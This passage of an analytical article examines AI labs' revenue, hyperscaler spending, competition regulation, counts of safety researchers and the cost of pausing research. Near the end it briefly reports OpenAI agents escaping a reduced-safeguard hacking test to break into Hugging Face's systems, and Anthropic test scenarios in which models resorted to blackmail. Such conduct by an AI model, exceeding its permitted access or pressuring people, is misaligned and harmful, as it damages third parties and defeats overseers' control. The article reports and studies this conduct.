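The correction does not reduce the $105 billion, because that total used OpenAI's lower August figure. It does give a rough idea of how much the mix of gross and net reporting matters. If the accounting method explains the whole difference between $70 billion and $50 billion, partners kept about 29% of what OpenAI's customers paid. The table applies that share to both labs, although Anthropic's real share may be quite different:

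| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (gross and net) | $65 billion | $40 billion | $105 billion |
| Both gross | $65 billion | $56 billion | $121 billion |
| Both net | $46 billion | $40 billion | $86 billion |

Combining gross and net revenue also slightly exaggerates growth, because Anthropic, which reports gross, accounted for $9 billion of the $30 billion total at the start of the year and $65 billion of the $105 billion by late summer. With both labs on a net basis, the same assumption gives growth of about 3.2-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

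OpenAI's reported accounts are a further check. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, from November 2026, the company had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of $40 billion as of mid-August, the middle of the quarter, so the OpenAI part of the total looks about right. The September run rate of $50 billion is harder to reconcile with the accounts, because it means about $4.2 billion in that month and leaves only $5.8 billion for July and August together. OpenAI's revenue must have jumped in September, unless the run rate includes something that the accounts do not.

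OpenAI's accounts for 2025 reportedly show revenue of $13.07 billion, although its year-end run rate was about $21 billion. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public should be the best source for Anthropic's revenue, since such filings include audited accounts, which would be more reliable than a leaked run rate.

### Why $733 billion divided by $105 billion says little about profit

The 2026 edition's $733 billion of planned hyperscaler capex is seven times the labs' $105 billion in revenue, so it is tempting to conclude that the industry spends seven dollars for every dollar it earns. The ratio does not show that, for several reasons:

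- The companies are different. OpenAI and Anthropic earn the revenue, while the hyperscalers do the spending and also earn money from search, advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services.
- It leaves out other AI revenue. You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion in annualized revenue for all generative AI in June, which would reduce the ratio to about four.
- It sets a multi-year investment against a single year's revenue. If the equipment lasted five years on average, the annual cost of the $733 billion would be about $147 billion.
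- It omits the cost of electricity, staff and research, so a low ratio would not prove that anyone was making a profit.

Cahn's method is a better test. It doubles the cost of a data center to allow its users a 50% gross margin. Applied to the full $733 billion, it gives a revenue target of almost $1.5 trillion over the life of the equipment, or about $293 billion a year for five years. This overstates the target for AI, because some of the capex is for other purposes. On the other hand, the hyperscalers will buy more equipment next year, and more revenue will be needed to cover it. AI revenue was well short of the target in mid-2026, but would exceed it if revenue doubled.

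### Can the labs pay their way?

The first argument that the two labs are commercially sustainable is their growth. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and You and Bye think it would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. OpenAI's losses have also fallen relative to its revenue. It had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, or $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.09 per dollar. Adjusted losses usually leave out some costs, such as employees' share awards, so the true improvement may be smaller.

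Investors have been willing to cover these losses. According to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026), Anthropic's post-money valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, the month OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $840 billion. By May, Anthropic had chosen investors to lead a round at a $900 billion valuation, according to a news item alongside The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The February valuation was 42 times Anthropic's run rate at the start of the year, and $900 billion is about 14 times its run rate in July. The dates don't match exactly, but revenue clearly grew faster than the valuation, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the higher price. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate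 obstacle to more computing power.

Supporters also point out that today's data centers have customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts them with the fiber-optic cables of the dotcom era, because buyers with revenue have taken the new capacity before it has power. The difference is real, but some of those buyers are labs that pay with investors' money, so their orders reflect expected demand, which may not arrive. The same analysis warns that even if AI use grows very fast, much of the capacity under construction could be surplus.

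In November 2026, a panel of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). This is true of OpenAI, whose third-quarter revenue and adjusted loss imply costs of about $21 billion, more than twice its revenue. The loss also grew in absolute terms, and in that quarter alone it was more than half the total for all of 2025.

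PitchBook puts OpenAI's total infrastructure obligations at about $1.2 trillion. It expects the company's committed spending on compute to rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, when it projects revenue of only about $62 billion. That revenue projection looks low, because OpenAI's annual run rate was already near $50 billion in September 2026. Growth of 27% a year would raise the run rate to $80 billion two years later, enough to cover the compute commitments but no other costs. That is much slower than OpenAI's earlier growth, which tripled its revenue in a year, but Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that the run rate had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

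## How the figures entered debates about competition and safety

Benaich and Hogarth connected the costs in the State of AI Report to both competition and safety. The costs affect how many labs can compete, because a lab that cannot pay for its own computing needs a partner that can. They also affect safety, because a company with large bills may find it hard to slow down.

### Partnerships and pseudo-acquisitions

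*State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) reported that the computing needs of large AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, while academics' share of such projects had fallen from about 60% to almost nothing. Benaich and Hogarth thought this was bad for safety and for the variety of research ideas. But they also reported that Stability AI had trained an image model for less than $600,000, and took this as a sign that small labs could produce breakthroughs too.

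Two years later the emphasis was on big technology companies. Benaich argued that computing had become so expensive that labs increasingly relied on partnerships with these companies. Regulators feared that the companies were in effect buying out their competition, or giving favorable terms to the labs they had invested in. Regulators were also nervous about Nvidia's investments, and France was considering charges against the company.

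Benaich expected weaker labs to consolidate, since their models performed about equally well and cost a lot to build. Because regulators might block an ordinary takeover, companies had begun to use what he called pseudo-acquisitions. In these deals, a large company hires the founders and much of the team, the start-up stops building models and concentrates on business customers, and a licensing deal pays off its investors. Microsoft did this with Inflection, and Amazon with Adept. Air Street Press called the arrangement a "convenient exit route" for founders and investors who were unwilling to bear the growing costs.

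The method did not reliably avoid merger control. In September 2024, a month before the deck appeared, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

Benaich predicted in 2023 that the CMA or the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI on competition grounds, and a year later he fairly marked the prediction as correct. The CMA asked for comments on the partnership in December 2023 to help it decide whether the deal amounted to a merger. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Alphabet to hand over information about their partnerships, though for a market study rather than a case against any of them. The FTC could compel the companies to provide their own figures, so it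 had little need for those in the State of AI Report.

FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that the partnerships could make it harder for labs to change cloud providers and for other companies to get computing power and engineers, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. In March 2025 the CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI without ruling on whether it harms competition. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so there was no merger to review. The CMA had dropped its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in late 2024, also because the deals did not meet the legal tests for a merger review.

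Defenders of the partnerships reply that there would be fewer frontier labs without them. Google could fund its models from its other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside money and other companies' data centers. By 2026 Benaich counted both among the three leading labs, and Anthropic led one of the main rankings. The French lab Mistral also gained a sales channel when Microsoft began offering Mistral's best model to cloud customers. This is a good reply to the claim that partnerships prevent competition at the frontier, although a partner may still gain influence over a lab or treat its rivals unfairly. The reply does not apply to pseudo-acquisitions, because they remove a competitor.

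In the 2026 edition, Benaich also applied spending figures to competition between countries. He compared the $733 billion in planned hyperscaler capex with a European program for large AI data centers, which starts with €1 billion of EU money and seeks up to €10 billion in public funding and at least €20 billion from private investors. He acknowledged that these are different measures and that the program is only part of Europe's investment. National AI programs that he selected from around the world had pledged about $138 billion. Many of these countries depend on American suppliers even if they own their data centers, because they buy their chips from Nvidia, which reported more than $30 billion in revenue from such programs in one financial year.

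### The count of safety researchers

The first figures on safety were staff counts. Benaich and Hogarth found fewer than 100 researchers working on AI alignment at the core AGI labs in 2021. In the 2022 launch text, they estimated that there were 300 safety researchers "at large AI labs", which would mean the number had tripled in a year.

The number of safety researchers at large labs probably hadn't reached 300 in 2022. The State of AI slide gives 300 as the number of people working full-time on AI safety and does not mention large labs. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* separately estimated that there were 277 technical researchers across the whole field, including nonprofits, with a range of 99 to 558. The launch text therefore seems to have compared the labs alone in 2021 with the entire field in 2022. Benaich still described the 300 as lab researchers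 on his reference page in July 2026.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), an update of the separate count, estimates that the field has grown to about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in other safety work, from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022.

### Hogarth's essay and the report's readers

Hogarth made the clearest use of the report's figures in a policy campaign in April 2023, when he published an essay in the Financial Times calling on labs and governments to slow the race to AGI. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) introduced him as an investor and co-author of the State of AI Report.

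Hogarth's essay, which also appears in Today in the Markets as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, cites the 2021 edition's count of fewer than 100 alignment researchers. Hogarth added that such researchers made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's. He used these numbers to argue that the labs were putting most of their resources into making AI more capable rather than safer.

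Hogarth also wrote that money was driving the race. He said that DeepMind had received $23 million in 2012, whereas at least eight organizations had raised $20 billion "cumulatively in 2023". He gave no source for either amount. If the $20 billion figure covers 2023, it cannot come from the report, because the latest edition at the time dated from October 2022. It also fits poorly with the next edition, which counted $18 billion for all generative AI companies by October 2023. Hogarth may have meant everything the eight had ever raised. The essay used the report's safety data, but there is no sign that it used the report's investment data.

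Hogarth wanted governments to control access to the most advanced chips and turn the leading labs into something like CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. He also wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race, and acknowledged that he owned a small stake in Anthropic.

Two months later the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic and three other AI companies at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from later price rises. The register gave December 2025 as the end of his term, but AISI still listed him as chair in June 2026. His appointment gave a former author of the report a role in public policy,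 but it does not show that the government relied on the report's figures.

The evidence that people outside the project have used the report consists mostly of general citations. Benaich lists The Economist, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and Harvard's Belfer Center among those that have cited it. He also writes that policymakers cite it widely, but his list includes no regulator, legislator or government department, and he does not specify which figures anyone used. The list is good evidence that the report has a large and serious readership, but it does not show that any decision depended on the report.

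Numbers from the report can also be misdescribed as they circulate. The blog survival8 (2025) described the report's figure for safety organizations' total annual budgets as spending on "external safety evaluation", which is only part of what these organizations do.

### A year of safety budgets and a day of lab spending

The 2025 edition's best-known claim about safety, which the blog misstated, compares spending by safety organizations with spending by frontier labs. Air Street Press wrote that 11 major American safety organizations would spend $133 million in 2025, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". Benaich wrote in his executive summary that the leading labs "collectively spend" more than this in a day.

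The launch essay gives no figure for the labs' spending, but for its claim to be true they would have to spend $133 million a day, or $48.5 billion a year. OpenAI's reported revenue and operating loss for 2025 imply costs of about $34 billion, or $93 million a day. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other labs would together have needed to spend another $40 million a day, or about $14.6 billion a year. That seems likely, so the claim is probably true of total spending. However, "burn" usually means losing money, and OpenAI's operating loss was $57 million a day. In that sense, the other labs would together have had to lose $76 million a day, which is much less certain.

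The comparison also leaves out the labs' own safety work. If labs with combined costs of $48.5 billion devoted 1% of that to safety, they would spend $485 million, more than three times the total for the 11 organizations. The comparison also omits government bodies and groups outside the United States, including AISI. Outside funding is not entirely separate from the labs either. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund, which the labs' industry association supports, among the principal backers of FAR.AI, a safety research group.

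Such a comparison can also change considerably depending on how one company is classified. In 2022, Benaich and Hogarth counted Anthropic's fundraising as safety money and still found that total safety funding was less than DeepMind's 2018 operating costs. In the 2025 comparison, Anthropic presumably counts as a frontier lab.

So the $133 million helps show how little money is available to people who can check the labs' claims independently, but it is a poor measure of global spending on AI safety. In-house researchers cannot fully replace these people, because a lab decides what its own staff study and publish.

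Outside groups must also compete with the labs for staff. AISI pays most of its employees no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The labs' wealth makes independent safety work more expensive, even if the labs spend some of that wealth on safety.

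### Whether the labs can afford to slow down

In 2024 Benaich described a shift "from safety to acceleration" and attributed it to the labs' need to sell more to businesses and consumers. Companies that had warned of human extinction a year earlier now had products to promote. This is a reasonable guess about their motives, but revenue figures cannot confirm it, since the labs could also have talked less about extinction because they were less worried.

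By the 2026 edition, the labs were again discussing restraint. During a hacking-skills test run with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benaich reports that OpenAI then disclosed a pause in some of its frontier reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, and that Anthropic described pauses in selected research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and employees of frontier labs later called for international coordination and slower capability gains.

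Benaich writes that the labs' leaders disagree about outside evaluation and about how much each lab should decide for itself. He asks who could require a pause, what would allow research to restart, and how anyone would verify compliance, but he does not advocate a particular plan. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

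Slowing down could be expensive for the labs, judging by Benaich's figures, though his summary does not connect these proposals to the labs' finances. A lab must generally pay for the computing it has contracted for even if research stops, and OpenAI's commitments rise steeply until 2028. Investors have also paid for future growth, so a lab that stopped improving its models might struggle to raise money to cover its losses. Benaich jokes that companies that don't die trying to reach the frontier "live long enough to serve inference", a business where prices are falling fast.

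The main reply is that a lab can pause capability research without closing its business, a distinction made in the policy proposals Benaich describes. Many of the chips used for training can also run models for customers, so the lab could still use much of the computing capacity it has contracted for. It would save money on training, and You and Bye expected revenue to keep rising for a while even without better models.

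How well this would work depends largely on who else pauses and for how long. If one lab paused alone, its customers could soon buy better models elsewhere, or equally good ones for much less. If all the frontier labs paused together, none would lose customers to a rival's new model, although more efficient ways of running existing models could still push prices down. This may be why Amodei and the employees asked for coordination. A pause of a few months would be far easier to finance than a delay until 2040, because the labs and their suppliers have planned their data centers around years of growth.

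Supporters of commercial labs add that sales can pay for safety research. In one Anthropic experiment that Benaich cites, training models on documents explaining the company's principles and stories illustrating them reduced blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19%. But income does not guarantee such work. According to Hogarth's essay, 42% of Anthropic's team worked on alignment in 2021, before the company had released a commercial model, so investors rather than customers were paying for it. Hogarth still thought that Anthropic was "locked in the same race".

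Serving customers during a pause would also make the pause harder to verify. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the lab uses the best ones to improve it, so much of the computing resembles ordinary inference. An inspector who saw only that a data center was busy could not tell whether it was being used to serve customers or to train the next model.
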